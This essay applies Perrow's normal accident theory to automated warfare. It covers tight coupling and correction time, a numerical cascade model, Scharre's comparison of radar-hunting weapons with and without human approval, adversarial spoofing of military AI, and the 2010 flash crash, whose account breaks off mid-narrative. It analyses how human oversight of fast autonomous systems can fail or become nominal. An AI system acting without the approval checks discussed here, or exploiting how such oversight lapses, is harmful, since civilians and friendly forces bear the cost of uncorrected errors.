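# Normal accidents and high-reliability organisations in automated conflict

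## Perrow's theory of normal accidents

Automated conflict is fighting, or preparation for it, in which machines make or shape decisions faster than people can review them. Examples include air-defence weapons that classify aircraft and fire on them, early-warning networks that turn satellite and radar signals into reports of attack, software that proposes targets for strikes, and cyber programs that break into networks or lock intruders out. People usually still have a role in these systems, but often they have only seconds or minutes to approve or reject a machine's result, and they have not seen the data behind it.

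*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, traces existing scholarship on the safety of military technology to an older debate between two schools about whether good management can keep such systems from failing badly. Normal accident theorists hold that some systems will sooner or later have serious accidents because of the way their parts connect, however well people run them. High-reliability theorists point to organisations that run hazardous technologies with far fewer serious failures than the hazards would suggest.

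The American sociologist Charles Perrow founded the normal accidents school. He wrote a paper for the presidential commission on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He published the core of his argument in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) and extended it to chemical plants, ships, aircraft, dams and weapons in *Normal Accidents* (1984, second edition 1999).

### Two kinds of accident

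Perrow first sorts mishaps by how far they spread. He describes a plant at four levels: parts (such as a valve), units (a steam generator), subsystems (a cooling loop) and the whole system. He calls a mishap an incident if it stays within a part or unit, and an accident if it disrupts a subsystem or the whole system.

Perrow then divides accidents by how the failures connect. In a component-failure accident, something breaks and the consequences follow a sequence that the designers foresaw, as when a crane's cable snaps and the load lands on the boiler underneath. In a system accident, several failures, each perhaps trivial, interact in a way that nobody foresaw, and for some critical period the operators cannot make sense of what is happening. Perrow also calls the system accident a "normal accident", meaning that its possibility is built into the system, not that it happens often. He compares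 it to death, which is normal but happens to each person only once.

System accidents are a small minority of accidents. Dick Piccard's *Book Review* (2011), written for a university course, gives Perrow's estimates for American nuclear plants in the early 1980s: operators filed about 3,000 event reports a year, roughly a tenth of those described accidents, and 5 to 10 per cent of the accidents were system accidents. That is 15 to 30 system accidents a year across the industry, none of which had hurt anyone outside a plant.

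Perrow also defines normal accidents narrowly. In an encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, he excludes the Challenger shuttle, Bhopal, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez oil spill, because in each case designers, managers and workers made large, avoidable mistakes. The purest system accident happens when nobody is under pressure to produce and nobody does anything seriously wrong. The theory therefore leaves out most of the disasters people associate with it. It would also leave out many military ones, such as a missile crew shooting down an airliner after skipping a mandatory check, because better discipline could have prevented them.

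### Complexity and coupling

Two properties make a system prone to normal accidents. The first is interactive complexity, the degree to which the system's parts can affect each other in unplanned, unfamiliar or invisible ways. Its opposite is linear interaction, where each step affects the next in an expected order, or at least visibly.

Perrow's example of a complex interaction is the tanker Dauntless Colocotronis, which grazed a submerged wreck in the Mississippi. The wreck cut a gash exactly where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, leaked past a shaft seal into the engine room, evaporated there and exploded. The crew fought the fire with water hoses, which spread the oil. The oil tank and the engine room interacted because they happened to be close together, not because anyone had designed them to.

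A system can be sophisticated without being complex in Perrow's sense. He considers building F-16 fighters difficult but linear, and a university complex. Complex and linear systems differ only slightly in degree. Piccard puts the share of linear interactions at perhaps 90 per cent in complex systems and 99 per cent in linear ones. Perrow lists the features that make a system more complex or more linear.

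| Feature | Complex system | Linear system |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | Unrelated equipment sits side by side | Equipment stands well apart |
| Connections | One component serves several functions | Each connection serves one purpose |
| Subsystems | Interlinked | Separate |
| Replacing people or materials | Hard | Easy |
| Feedback loops | Many, some of them unfamiliar | Few |
| Controls | Numerous, with effects on one another | Single-purpose |
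| Information | Operators infer the state of the system | Operators observe it |
| Understanding of the process | Partial | Thorough |

The shared component in the second row matters especially for safety because it allows common-mode failures, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent parts at once. Engineers usually guard against failure by adding backups, but backups add parts and connections of their own. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan, a piece of zirconium sheet that a safety committee had insisted on adding tore loose, blocked the coolant and let part of the core melt. Perrow counts Fermi as a component-failure accident, but it shows how a safety device can itself be the part that fails.

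The other property, tight coupling, means that a change in one part reaches the next before anyone can intervene. Two terms from Perrow's list of its characteristics recur in discussions of automated weapons: slack and buffers. Slack is the spare time, resources or alternative methods that let people absorb a failure. Buffers delay, check or stop an error on its way to the next step.

| Feature | Tight coupling | Loose coupling |
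|---|---|---|
| Time | The process cannot wait | Delay does little harm |
| Order of steps | Fixed | Open to change |
| Ways to reach the goal | One | Several |
| Slack | Little | Ample |
| Buffers and backups | Only those the designers provided | People can improvise more |
| Substitutes | Few, and planned in advance | Often at hand |

Complexity causes unexpected failures, and tight coupling leaves too little time to recover from them. Perrow therefore classifies systems by both properties in a chart with four cells.

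| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, power grids, rail and marine transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions, nuclear weapons accidents, military early warning |
| Loose coupling | Assembly lines, trade schools, the post office | Universities, research firms, mining, "military adventures" |

A dam can fail catastrophically, but its failure is comprehensible. A university produces surprises all the time but has weeks to deal with them. Only systems that are both complex and tightly coupled are prone to system accidents. Perrow places military activity in both of his complex categories. He classes "military adventures" as loosely coupled, because a campaign can go wrong in unexpected ways but commanders can usually halt, wait or try something else. He classes early warning as tightly coupled. The risk of system accidents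 in automated conflict therefore depends largely on whether software makes loosely coupled parts of a campaign tightly coupled.

Perrow was less worried about early warning than the chart would suggest. He wrote that birds, space launches and atmospheric disturbances produced so many false alarms that the system "probably has its responses worked out quite well", and he thought the false attack warning of 9 November 1979 supported this. His judgement concerned how well crews screen false alarms and did not rule out accidental war. He still put nuclear weapons, along with nuclear power, among the technologies to abandon when he sorted technologies by their catastrophic potential and the cost of doing without them.

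A system's position on Perrow's chart can change. Air traffic control became less tightly coupled when separation rules and narrow flight lanes gave controllers room to work. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability*, a paper that proposes a systems approach to safety, argues that Perrow recognises the difficulties but is needlessly pessimistic about dealing with them. His own example of air traffic control supports that criticism. He replies that some processes cannot work without their complexity, and that looser coupling makes a system less efficient. A military buyer who wants a faster weapon than the enemy's will find that loss of efficiency hard to accept.

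### Three Mile Island

The second reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, was running at 97 per cent power on 28 March 1979. At 36 seconds past four in the morning, the pumps that fed water to its steam generators stopped. The trigger was probably a leak of perhaps a cupful of water into the air lines controlling the valves of a water-purifying unit. Without feedwater, the steam generators, which carried heat away from the reactor, would soon boil dry, so the safety system shut down the turbine within two seconds.

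For a few more seconds the plant worked as designed. The reactor's coolant heated and expanded, and a relief valve opened on top of the pressuriser, a tank of water and steam that regulates the pressure. At eight seconds the control rods dropped into the core and stopped the chain reaction, although radioactive decay went on producing heat. At thirteen seconds the pressure had fallen far enough for the relief valve to close, but it stuck open.

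Emergency feedwater pumps had started in the meantime, and at fourteen seconds an operator noted that they were running. But a closed valve blocked each of the two lines. According to Perrow, workers had left the valves shut after a routine test. Two lights on the control panel showed that the valves were closed. A maintenance tag hid one light, and nobody knows why the operators missed the other.

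The relief valve was harder to diagnose because its light misled the operators. The valve had stuck once before in the same unit, and the plant had then installed a cheap indicator light that showed the signal sent to the valve, not the valve's position. When the signal to close went out, the light went off and the operators assumed the valve was shut. The US nuclear regulator's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains that no instrument measured the water level in the core either, so operators judged it by the level in the pressuriser.

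The water level in the pressuriser was rising. Two minutes in, high-pressure pumps began sending about 1,000 gallons a minute into the reactor. The operators had been taught to fear a completely full pressuriser, which would make the pressure hard to control and might damage the plant, so they shut off one pump and throttled the other to less than a tenth of that flow. At five and a half minutes, the water in the core began turning to steam. The steam pushed water up into the pressuriser and raised its level further, which seemed to confirm that the reactor had plenty of water. More than a hundred alarms had gone off by then, and the operators could not use them to tell one fault from another.

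Somebody found the closed feedwater valves after eight minutes, and an operator opened them. The operators took two hours and 22 minutes to shut a backup valve behind the stuck relief valve. More than a third of the reactor's coolant had drained away by then, and over half the core melted. Perrow credits the closing of the backup valve to the insight of someone who had just arrived in the control room, though the testimony conflicts on who it was.

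These two delays are correction times, meaning the time it takes to detect, understand and halt an error. They differ so much because one indicator light showed the first fault, though the operators overlooked it, while another light concealed the second. The failures all occurred within the first thirteen seconds, and they interacted both physically and through the operators' understanding of the plant. Investigators judged that eight minutes without emergency feedwater had no significant effect on the outcome. But the dry steam generators let the coolant heat up and expand, which helped to raise the level that the operators were misreading and gave them a second problem to deal with.

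Accounts differ on whether the Three Mile Island accident was avoidable. The President's Commission chiefly blamed the operators. Consultants from the Essex Corporation, working for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, blamed the equipment design, the way the control room presented information, the emergency procedures and the training. Perrow called most of the mistakes "retrospective errors" because actions such as cutting back the pumps became errors only once people knew which kind of accident they were in.

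Others had foreseen the accident, which is more awkward for Perrow's theory. Valves of this type had stuck at least eleven times at other plants. In September 1977 one stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators throttled the pumps in the same way, but that reactor was at about 9 per cent power and was not damaged. An engineer at another utility had described a very similar sequence in a memo. His memo and the warnings from Davis-Besse went unresolved for months at the reactor's builder, Babcock & Wilcox, whose experts could not agree on whether the pressuriser or the core was in greater danger.

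Perrow answers that warnings stand out only afterwards. The regulator was receiving some 2,000 event reports a year and had no workable way to analyse them. The builder issued new instructions after the accident, but within months they proved dangerous at another plant and were revised back towards the old ones. This is a good defence of the operators, but it gives less support to the word "unpreventable", since a sensor on the valve itself would very likely have cut the two-hour delay to minutes. A more modest claim is still defensible, which is that engineers can prevent this accident from recurring, but the next one will come from a combination they have not thought of. Perrow found the same lack of direct monitoring in the American early-warning system, where staff at the air defence headquarters knew what they had told their equipment to transmit but had no monitor showing what it actually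 sent.

### Who should be in charge

Perrow argues that these two properties require conflicting forms of command. In a tightly coupled system, a disturbance spreads quickly and the remedy has to follow a fixed sequence. Only people at the top see the state of the whole system, so they should hold authority, and everyone else should follow orders or the manual at once. In a complex system, small failures interact in ways the manual does not cover. Only the people close to the equipment can work out what is happening, so they need the freedom to depart from the manual.

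Dams need central control, universities can leave decisions to departments, and post offices can work either way. Nuclear plants and warning networks need both central control and local decision-making, but an organisation cannot drill people in unquestioning obedience and also expect them to disobey at the right moment. Perrow reports going over this problem endlessly: "we could not find a way to have both." He found that designers and managers prefer central control, so risky systems tend to err towards centralisation.

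Automation is also a form of centralisation. Discussing the space programme, Perrow describes an engineering view that people near a disturbance cannot act quickly enough or understand enough, so designers should give as many human tasks as possible to machines. He classes this as a recommendation to centralise. An air-defence battery that fires by a programmed rule carries out a decision its designers made years earlier for every site where the software runs. This meets the demand of tight coupling very well, but it does not help a crew who notice that a supposed attacker is climbing when it should be diving, unless they have the time and authority to overrule the program.

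The best-known reply is that an organisation can divide the two kinds of authority between different activities. Soule, in *HRO 7 NAT and HRO*, a practitioner's introduction to the dispute, cites a 1995 study of nuclear submarines in which Bierly and Spender argued that an organisation can centralise design and management practices while leaving operating decisions to the people on the spot. High-reliability theorists build on arrangements of this kind. The division helps when the crew has time to decide, but Perrow's difficulty returns when the process moves faster than the crew can respond.

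### Can anyone measure it?

The chart's two axes have no units, and Perrow placed each system on it by judgement. In *The limits of normal accident theory*, Andrew Hopkins objects that the concepts are too ill-defined to settle what the theory covers. He adds that it applies to only a very small category of accidents and appears to be wrong in some crucial respects. Perrow would concede that the category is small, but the vagueness is harder to dismiss, and his own writing supports Hopkins on this point. In the 1981 article he treats "highly interactive" and "tightly coupled" as the same thing, but in the book he makes them separate axes. Readers still confuse the two. Soule, for example, describes tight coupling as many connections between subsystems, which is much closer to what Perrow means by complexity.

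There is also a problem of timing. If analysts learn how tightly a system is coupled only by watching it fail, then "tightly coupled systems have system accidents" comes close to being true by definition. Perrow half admits this when he writes of an everyday chain of mishaps that the system was suddenly more tightly coupled than anyone had realised. The error can run the other way too. Many people expected computer failures to cascade around the world when the year 2000 arrived. The failures that did occur stayed isolated, and Perrow concluded that "the world is not as tightly coupled as many of us thought". (Whether any evidence could refute the theory is a question that the nuclear false alarms raise more sharply.)

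Coupling is easier to assess than complexity before anything goes wrong. An analyst can check most of the coupling list directly, by measuring how long a process can wait, counting the alternative routes to the goal, and seeing whether there are spare staff. Complexity concerns interactions that nobody has foreseen, so the analyst has to rely on proxies, such as how many subsystems share a component or how many readings are indirect.

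Frederick Wolf tried to test the theory quantitatively in the oil industry. His *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) noted how few tests there had been since 1984, and Perrow praised his earlier work with Eli Berniker for measuring both complexity and coupling effectively. In *Normal accident theory validated* (2002), Wolf studied 70 American refineries from 1993 to 1997. He measured reliability by the number of accidental releases of hazardous substances, and used the resources available to each refinery as an organisational factor related to coupling, reasoning that an organisation short of resources has little slack. Resources and releases were related at a significance level of .01, meaning that chance alone would produce an association this strong about one time in a hundred.

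"Validated" is too strong a word for this result. A significance level doesn't show how large the effect was. A count of releases presumably mixes system accidents with ordinary leaks and broken parts, which the theory does not set out to explain. Money also pays for training, maintenance and experienced staff, so a high-reliability theorist would have predicted the same result. The study does make it hard to treat coupling as a fixed property of a technology. Wolf concluded that tight coupling may come from managers' budget decisions as well as from the manufacturing process. If the same holds for weapons, a defence ministry could tighten the coupling of a warning centre or a targeting cell by cutting its night shift, without changing the software.

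## Whether faster decisions tighten coupling

Cutting a night shift tightens coupling because the remaining staff take longer to catch an error. Faster software can also tighten it, depending on what has become faster, because more happens before anyone catches the error.

### Four meanings of speed

The speed of automated conflict can mean any of four things. Decision tempo is the number of consequential decisions a system makes in a given time. Time to effect is the delay between a decision and its result, such as a missile's flight time. Correction time is how long it takes to detect, understand and halt an error, as at Three Mile Island. Authority, meaning who may act without asking anyone else, isn't a speed, but removing an approval usually makes a process faster.

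Early accounts of the 2026 American campaign against Iran deal mostly with tempo. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that US Central Command used AI to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, more than double the tempo at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Cove, an Australian Army website, starts from about 900 strikes in the first twelve hours and concludes that people had less than 48 seconds to review each target. The arithmetic is correct, but it gives the average interval between strikes, which doesn't show how long a person spent reviewing each target. Fifty reviewers working in parallel would have had 40 minutes for each target, and planners may have checked many targets before the war began.

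A long delay between an action and its effect can make a system safer if somebody can still intervene. Scharre (2016) recounts an example from the Kosovo war in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study for the Center for a New American Security. On 17 April 1999, the crew of an American F-15E launched a guided weapon at the reported position of a Serbian radar and steered it using video from a camera in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture cleared and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. Three seconds before impact, the weapons officer steered the weapon into an empty field. The coordinates had been wrong from the start, but the flight time and video link acted as a buffer. With the same flight time but no link, the weapon would probably have hit the church.

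The three parts of correction time do not necessarily speed up together. Better sensors shorten detection and a stop button shortens halting, but understanding is harder to speed up. When ice disabled the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot disengaged. Within eleven seconds, while the aircraft was still flying normally, the pilots recognised that they had lost their speed readings. They then misread the aircraft's behaviour, stalled it, and understood their mistake too late to recover. The Apollo 13 astronauts heard a bang and felt a jolt, but they and the ground controllers took 17 minutes to trace their strange instrument readings to a cause.

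Scharre distinguishes three arrangements of authority. A semi-autonomous system stops after each task and waits for approval. A supervised system carries on unless a person stops it. A fully autonomous system gives its operator no chance to intervene in time. The same software can run under any of these. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that the command's staff watch their AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps) and decide, daily and weekly, what to let them do alone. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said in October that there was still a human in the loop for all work. If he releases an agent from that rule, it will compute no faster than before, but it will go from one step to the next without waiting for a person.

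### Correction time against the interval between steps

Coupling depends mainly on the ratio of correction time to the interval between consequential steps, meaning steps that act on an earlier result and are hard to undo. This ratio is roughly the number of steps an error passes through before people halt it. If staff need one minute to correct an error and the system takes a step every two minutes, they can usually stop the error before the next step. If the system takes a step every five seconds, the error passes through twelve steps. Faster steps therefore tighten coupling only if correction does not speed up in the same proportion.

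A high tempo is compatible with loose coupling. A staff that approves a thousand unrelated targets a day may make more mistakes than one that approves a hundred, but a mistake about one bridge does not change the decision about the next. The relevant interval is the one along a chain of dependent decisions. (A shared source, such as an outdated map, can spoil many separate decisions at once, which is a common-mode failure and needs separate treatment.)

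The ratio also partly answers the complaint that Perrow's axes have no units. An analyst can read t from software logs, and can estimate T by planting errors in exercises and timing the staff. But examiners can only plant errors they have thought of. An exercise at Three Mile Island would more likely have tested an error like the closed feedwater valves than the stuck relief valve, which took far longer to diagnose. Measured correction times will therefore tend to be too short for the unfamiliar failures that Perrow's theory is about. The ratio also leaves out the rest of his list, such as whether there is more than one way to reach the goal.

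Several writers doubt that correction is keeping pace. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) warn in *Beyond Targeting*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that AI speeds up some steps of a decision more than others, so leaders who see quick results may underestimate how many people and how much time a judgement call needs. Officers may also do less cross-checking because they assume the software has already done it, in which case T would grow while t shrinks. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told the US Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep control, because AI leaves less time to intervene.

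These warnings are plausible, but nobody cited here measured how long errors took to correct before and after a unit adopted AI. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, argues that misclassifications spread through the targeting cycle when staff trust a tool beyond its tested reliability. He supports this with seven incidents or groups of incidents but doesn't give a correction time for any of them.

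Machines might also do the correcting. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue that acting early on poor information can stop a cascade that acting later on good information cannot, and compare this to closing borders at the start of a pandemic. They think manual oversight may fail at sufficient scale and automated oversight may become necessary despite its own risks. An automatic stop can cut T drastically because it halts a process before anyone understands what went wrong. It works well where stopping is safe, but stopping a defence during a real attack is often unsafe.

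### An illustration in numbers

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how strongly the ratio can matter. Suppose a cyber-defence program isolates any server it classifies as compromised, and it isolates a healthy one by mistake. Other machines that relied on that server begin to malfunction. The program treats the malfunctions as further signs of attack and isolates those machines too.

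Let R be the average number of further wrong actions that each wrong action causes at the next step. Engineers notice the problem and stop the program after time T, by which point the error has passed through n = T/t steps. The expected total of wrong actions, counting the original error, is

1 + R + R² + … + Rⁿ = (Rⁿ⁺¹ − 1)/(R − 1)

or simply n + 1 when R is exactly 1. With a correction time of 60 seconds, the totals are as follows.

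| R | One step every 30 s (n = 2) | One step every 5 s (n = 12) | One step every 5 s, with T cut to 10 s (n = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 2.00 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 3 | 13 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 4.75 | 387 | 4.75 |

When R is 1.5, making the program six times faster raises the total about eightyfold. When R is 0.5, the same change hardly matters, because each round of mistakes is half the size of the one before and the total never exceeds 2, however long the engineers take. The last column shows that if the engineers also become six times faster, the damage from each error returns to its old level at every value of R.

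The two quantities correspond loosely to Perrow's two axes. R depends on how strongly the parts affect one another, and n on how much happens before anyone can intervene. The danger comes from both being high, as his chart suggests. The match is loose because Perrow's complexity concerns interactions that nobody foresaw, while R can be high even when the interactions are well understood, as with fire in a dry forest.

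A faster program may also be more accurate, but whether that makes it safer depends on R. Suppose it makes six times as many decisions with a tenth of the error rate, and so 0.6 times as many first errors. If R is 1.5, each first error leads to so many more that the expected number of wrong actions still rises about 49 times. The error rate would have to fall to about 1/490 of its old level to break even. If R is 0.5, the faster program is safer, with about 0.69 times as many wrong actions as the slow one. The two programs are level when R is about 0.75, so even errors that would eventually die out can cancel a tenfold gain in accuracy.

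Even without any cascade, a low error rate can produce many accidents when a system is used often enough. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, put the number of possible encounters between Patriot air-defence batteries and friendly aircraft in the 2003 Iraq war in the millions. Scharre points out that a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting friendly forces would sound safe to most policymakers. At that rate, however, a major campaign could produce hundreds of attacks on friendly forces.

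### Testing the assumptions

The accuracy calculation keeps R fixed while the error rate falls, which may be too pessimistic. If a tenfold fall in the error rate also cut R tenfold, from 1.5 to 0.15, the fast program would produce only about a seventh as many wrong actions as the slow one.

I doubt the two usually fall together, since R describes how a program behaves after something has gone wrong. A program might classify ordinary network traffic almost perfectly and still misread the disturbance its own mistake caused, because its tests contained nothing similar. Scharre describes image-recognition networks that generally identified objects about as well as people did, yet labelled static and wavy lines as animals with more than 99.6 per cent confidence. That work is old by AI standards, but accuracy on normal cases still doesn't establish a value for R.

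The model also gives every error the same correction time, although real ones vary widely. Suppose that half of all errors take 30 seconds to correct and half take 90, which still averages one minute. With R at 1.5 and a step every five seconds, the average total is then about 2,230 wrong actions instead of 387. The slowest corrections account for nearly all the damage, so an average correction time from an exercise is a poor guide to risk. However, engineers may correct a large cascade sooner, because they might overlook one isolated server but would hardly overlook forty.

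Real cascades also stop when they run out of targets or ammunition. A program can't isolate 387 servers on a network of 200, and a battery can't fire more missiles than it has. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect artillery units that use AI to find targets faster to exhaust their ammunition quickly unless resupply also speeds up, and they propose AI tools for planning resupply. Faster resupply makes sense as logistics, but it would also remove an unintended limit on runaway firing.

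The enemy's response is the hardest part to model. An enemy may answer a mistaken strike with a deliberate one, which gives the first side a real reason to fire again. Halting one's own system after 60 seconds does not halt the enemy's, so the effective correction time lasts until both sides stop. An enemy may also hold back, as commanders sometimes do when they suspect a mistake, which would lower R. According to an essay from the Institute for National Strategic Studies, at the US National Defense University, military competition rewards those who act at computer speed, but this does not lessen the risk of escalation.

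### Scharre's radar-hunting weapons

Scharre approaches the same problem through what he calls damage potential, the amount of damage a failing system could do before a person can correct it. It depends on the hazard of the task, the time from failure to correction, the speed of attacks, the weapon's reach and how much ammunition it carries. He compares four weapons that attack radars and could all use the same sensor and targeting software. He supposes that the software in each one mistakes the same friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

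Two of the weapons exist. The high-speed anti-radiation missile (HARM) homes in on a radar that the missile's operator has already located. The Israeli Harpy circles over a wide area until it finds a radar, then dives into it. Israel still uses the Harpy and has supplied it to countries including South Korea and India, according to the Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race*, published in September 2026. The other two weapons are versions of an imaginary drone that carries several missiles and returns to base.

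| Weapon | Who picks the specific target | Room for the fault to do harm | Possible wrong attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM | The operator | About four and a half minutes of flight, with a narrow field of view | One per launch |
| Harpy | The weapon | More than two and a half hours over a wide area | One per launch, though operators may be unable to recall any already flying |
| Drone with human approval | The operator, after the drone reports a radar | A wide search, but each missile can strike only near the approved target | One per approval |
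| Drone without approval | The drone | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours and thousands of miles | As many as it has missiles |

Speed explains little of why the Harpy is more dangerous than the HARM. The Harpy takes far longer to strike, but it has more time and space in which to come across the wrong object, and nobody looks at that object before the Harpy dives.

The two drones differ only in whether they must ask an operator before each strike. An operator who sees one missile go wrong can refuse the next request, whereas a drone that needs no approval can keep attacking the wrong objects until it has no missiles left. Scharre compares the operator to a circuit breaker, the automatic halt in trading that American regulators turned to after the stock-market "flash crash" of 2010. In the ratio, requiring approval makes t at least as long as the operator's review.

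Scharre's argument also exposes a gap in the propagation model. Fifty Harpys with the same flaw could make fifty wrong attacks without any of them causing another, so R would be zero and the damage would still be large. He calls this the aggregate damage potential of all the copies in use. His example is eight F-22 fighters whose onboard computers all shut down when the aircraft crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Thousands of people are very unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time. Correction time still matters when weapons share a flaw, because operators can hold back those not yet launched.

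The comparison covers only how bad a failure could become. Scharre accepts that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than one under human control. The approval also has to be a real check, because an operator who accepts whatever appears on the screen adds a delay and corrects nothing. Scharre describes such a person as in the loop "in name only". The American C-RAM system, which shoots down rockets and mortar shells over military bases, suggests how a quick approval can still be useful. Computers track the shell and mark off the airspace around friendly aircraft. The operator only has to confirm that the target is a rocket or shell and that no friendly aircraft is in the way.

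Some attacks happen too fast for a person to approve each shot. Scharre counted at least 30 countries that have defensive weapons able to fire without waiting for approval. Countries have these weapons because a large salvo of missiles could overwhelm human operators. He compares this to chess, where teams of a human and a computer once beat computers playing alone. When they had only 30 to 60 seconds for each move, the human added nothing and sometimes introduced errors. Requiring approval loosens coupling only if the approver has enough time to make a useful judgement.

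### When faster analysis buys time

Faster analysis can give staff more time to catch an error before the next consequential step. Suppose a commander must decide on a strike within an hour and the analysis takes 50 minutes, which leaves ten for checking. If software cuts the analysis to five minutes, the staff have 55 minutes to check it. The strike need not happen any earlier, so the interval between consequential steps can stay the same.

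Air campaign planning is a more realistic case. American air staffs plan each day's missions over a 72-hour cycle. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco estimate that assigning and scheduling the aircraft takes 12 to 18 of those hours, and that software could produce a schedule in minutes, which people would review for a few hours. Planners could then spend more time on questions that need judgement.

The same software could make the plan easier to change. Planners now lock the target list 36 hours before the missions because a late addition takes aircraft from other targets and forces changes throughout the schedule. A program that recalculated the schedule quickly could offer several workable alternatives. The alternatives and the time saved would both add slack, so in this case faster computing would loosen the coupling. This use of the software is still a proposal, although delivery companies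 such as FedEx and UPS already reschedule this way.

Military officials describe two purposes for AI. Toropin (2026), in *Special operations commander says while AI could determine targets*, reports that officials at US Special Operations Command presented it as a way to give troops more time for their mission. Melissa Johnson, who runs the command's purchasing, said it should improve operators' judgement and take over routine work. An unnamed Pentagon official told Toropin that the department wants tools that speed up strikes by finding targets faster. Helen Toner, who leads the Georgetown centre, said both descriptions are true.

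Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, praised the speed of AI during the Iran campaign. In DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*, he says that AI lets leaders make decisions "faster than the enemy can react" and cuts work that took hours or days to seconds. He adds that humans will always make the final decision to shoot. That commitment establishes who has authority, but it could be met whether the person has ten seconds or ten hours to decide.

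The Pentagon's official strategy for military AI treats speed as an advantage in itself. The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, issued it as a memo on 9 January. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes the memo's claim that "speed wins", and Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes its statement that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". Much of this emphasis on speed concerns how fast the department adopts new AI rather than how fast it fires.

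Rapid adoption can still make errors take longer to correct. The strategy requires the department to adopt leading AI models within 30 days of their release, but Kane and Chaudhry argue that the department has not built enough capacity to evaluate them. Operators will then encounter failures that nobody has identified before, and will presumably need longer to understand them.

Commanders can use saved time to check more, act sooner or employ fewer people. In the best-known American example, the saving went largely towards employing fewer people. In 2022 the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, an AI platform that helps staffs find and prioritise targets, to do targeting work with 20 people that had taken 2,000 in Iraq in 2003. Many of the 2,000 probably spent their time moving data, so the reduction doesn't prove that targets are checked less carefully. But spare staff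 are a form of slack, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that pressure to cut people and time could leave a force less able to cope when the software fails.

The pressure to act sooner differs greatly from one task to another. A planned strike on a fixed building can usually wait while somebody checks it, but a mobile launcher may drive away and the response to an incoming missile can't wait. The pressure will also be hard to resist in a headquarters that measures its success by the number of targets it strikes. Even in air planning, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want to use the saved hours both to give people more time for judgement and to shorten the 72-hour cycle, but planners can't spend the hours they cut from the cycle on checking the plan.

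## Unplanned interactions between automated systems

Scharre extends Perrow's theory to military systems. He argues that they can be as complex as a reactor or a spacecraft, and that competition adds ways of failing that a reactor doesn't have. Everyone who works at a power plant wants its errors corrected, but an opponent in a war wants them to last and may have automated systems of its own that react to them.

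### The opponent as part of the system

Scharre lists six risks that arise when opposing automated systems interact. Incomplete information, a faster pace and unforeseen interactions between the two sides' systems can produce an accident that neither side wants. The other three are deliberate attacks, namely hacking, spoofing (sending false data) and "behavioral hacking" (exploiting a machine's predictable behavior).

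Secrecy makes interactions between opposing systems much harder to find in advance. Engineers at a nuclear plant can study the drawings for every pump and run the pumps together before they load any fuel, but two hostile armies can't inspect each other's air defences and drones or test them together. Each can test its software against a simulated enemy, but the simulation contains only what intelligence officers have learned and programmers have guessed. If each side's software has 1,000 relevant ways of behaving, an encounter between them has a million possible combinations, and neither side knows the enemy's 1,000 behaviours. Both sides will also keep updating their software during the war.

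A failure rate measured in trials may also not hold against an opponent. If software misidentifies one radar track in 10,000 during trials, that rate applies to tracks that occur by chance. An enemy who discovers which kind of track fools the software can send that kind every time, and the failure rate may then approach 100 per cent. Ordinary operating experience would not have revealed this, because such tracks were rare until somebody had a reason to produce them.

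Making the machine less predictable would protect it from this kind of exploitation, but its operators also need to predict it. Scharre defines control partly as the operator's ability to foresee what the system will do and when it will fail. If a weapon varies its behaviour to confuse the enemy, its crew will sometimes be unable to predict it either, and the enemy's automated systems will have to react to more unfamiliar behaviour.

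Scharre stretches Perrow's term by applying it to sabotage as well as accidents. If an enemy feeds false data to a battery and it shoots down a friendly aircraft, that is a successful attack, not an accident. The distinction matters because secrecy helps against an attacker, whereas two sides that fear an accidental clash would do better to tell each other something about how their systems behave. "Adversarial normal accident" is most useful as a name for accidents in which opposing systems interact in a way that neither side planned. A commander may have trouble telling an attack from an accident while it is happening.

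### The flash crash of 2010

Scharre's main example of such an interaction comes from finance. Rival trading firms hide their programs from one another, and these programs trade with each other faster than people can follow. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell about 1,000 points in minutes and then recovered most of the loss. Two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published a joint report on the crash that September. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, an article in the derivatives trade press, sets out their findings almost minute by minute.

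Investors were already nervous about a possible government default in Europe. The trouble began in the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. By early afternoon, standing orders to buy E-Minis had shrunk from $6 billion to about $2.65 billion. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company, which the press identified as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 of the contracts, worth $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a fall. It used a program that aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

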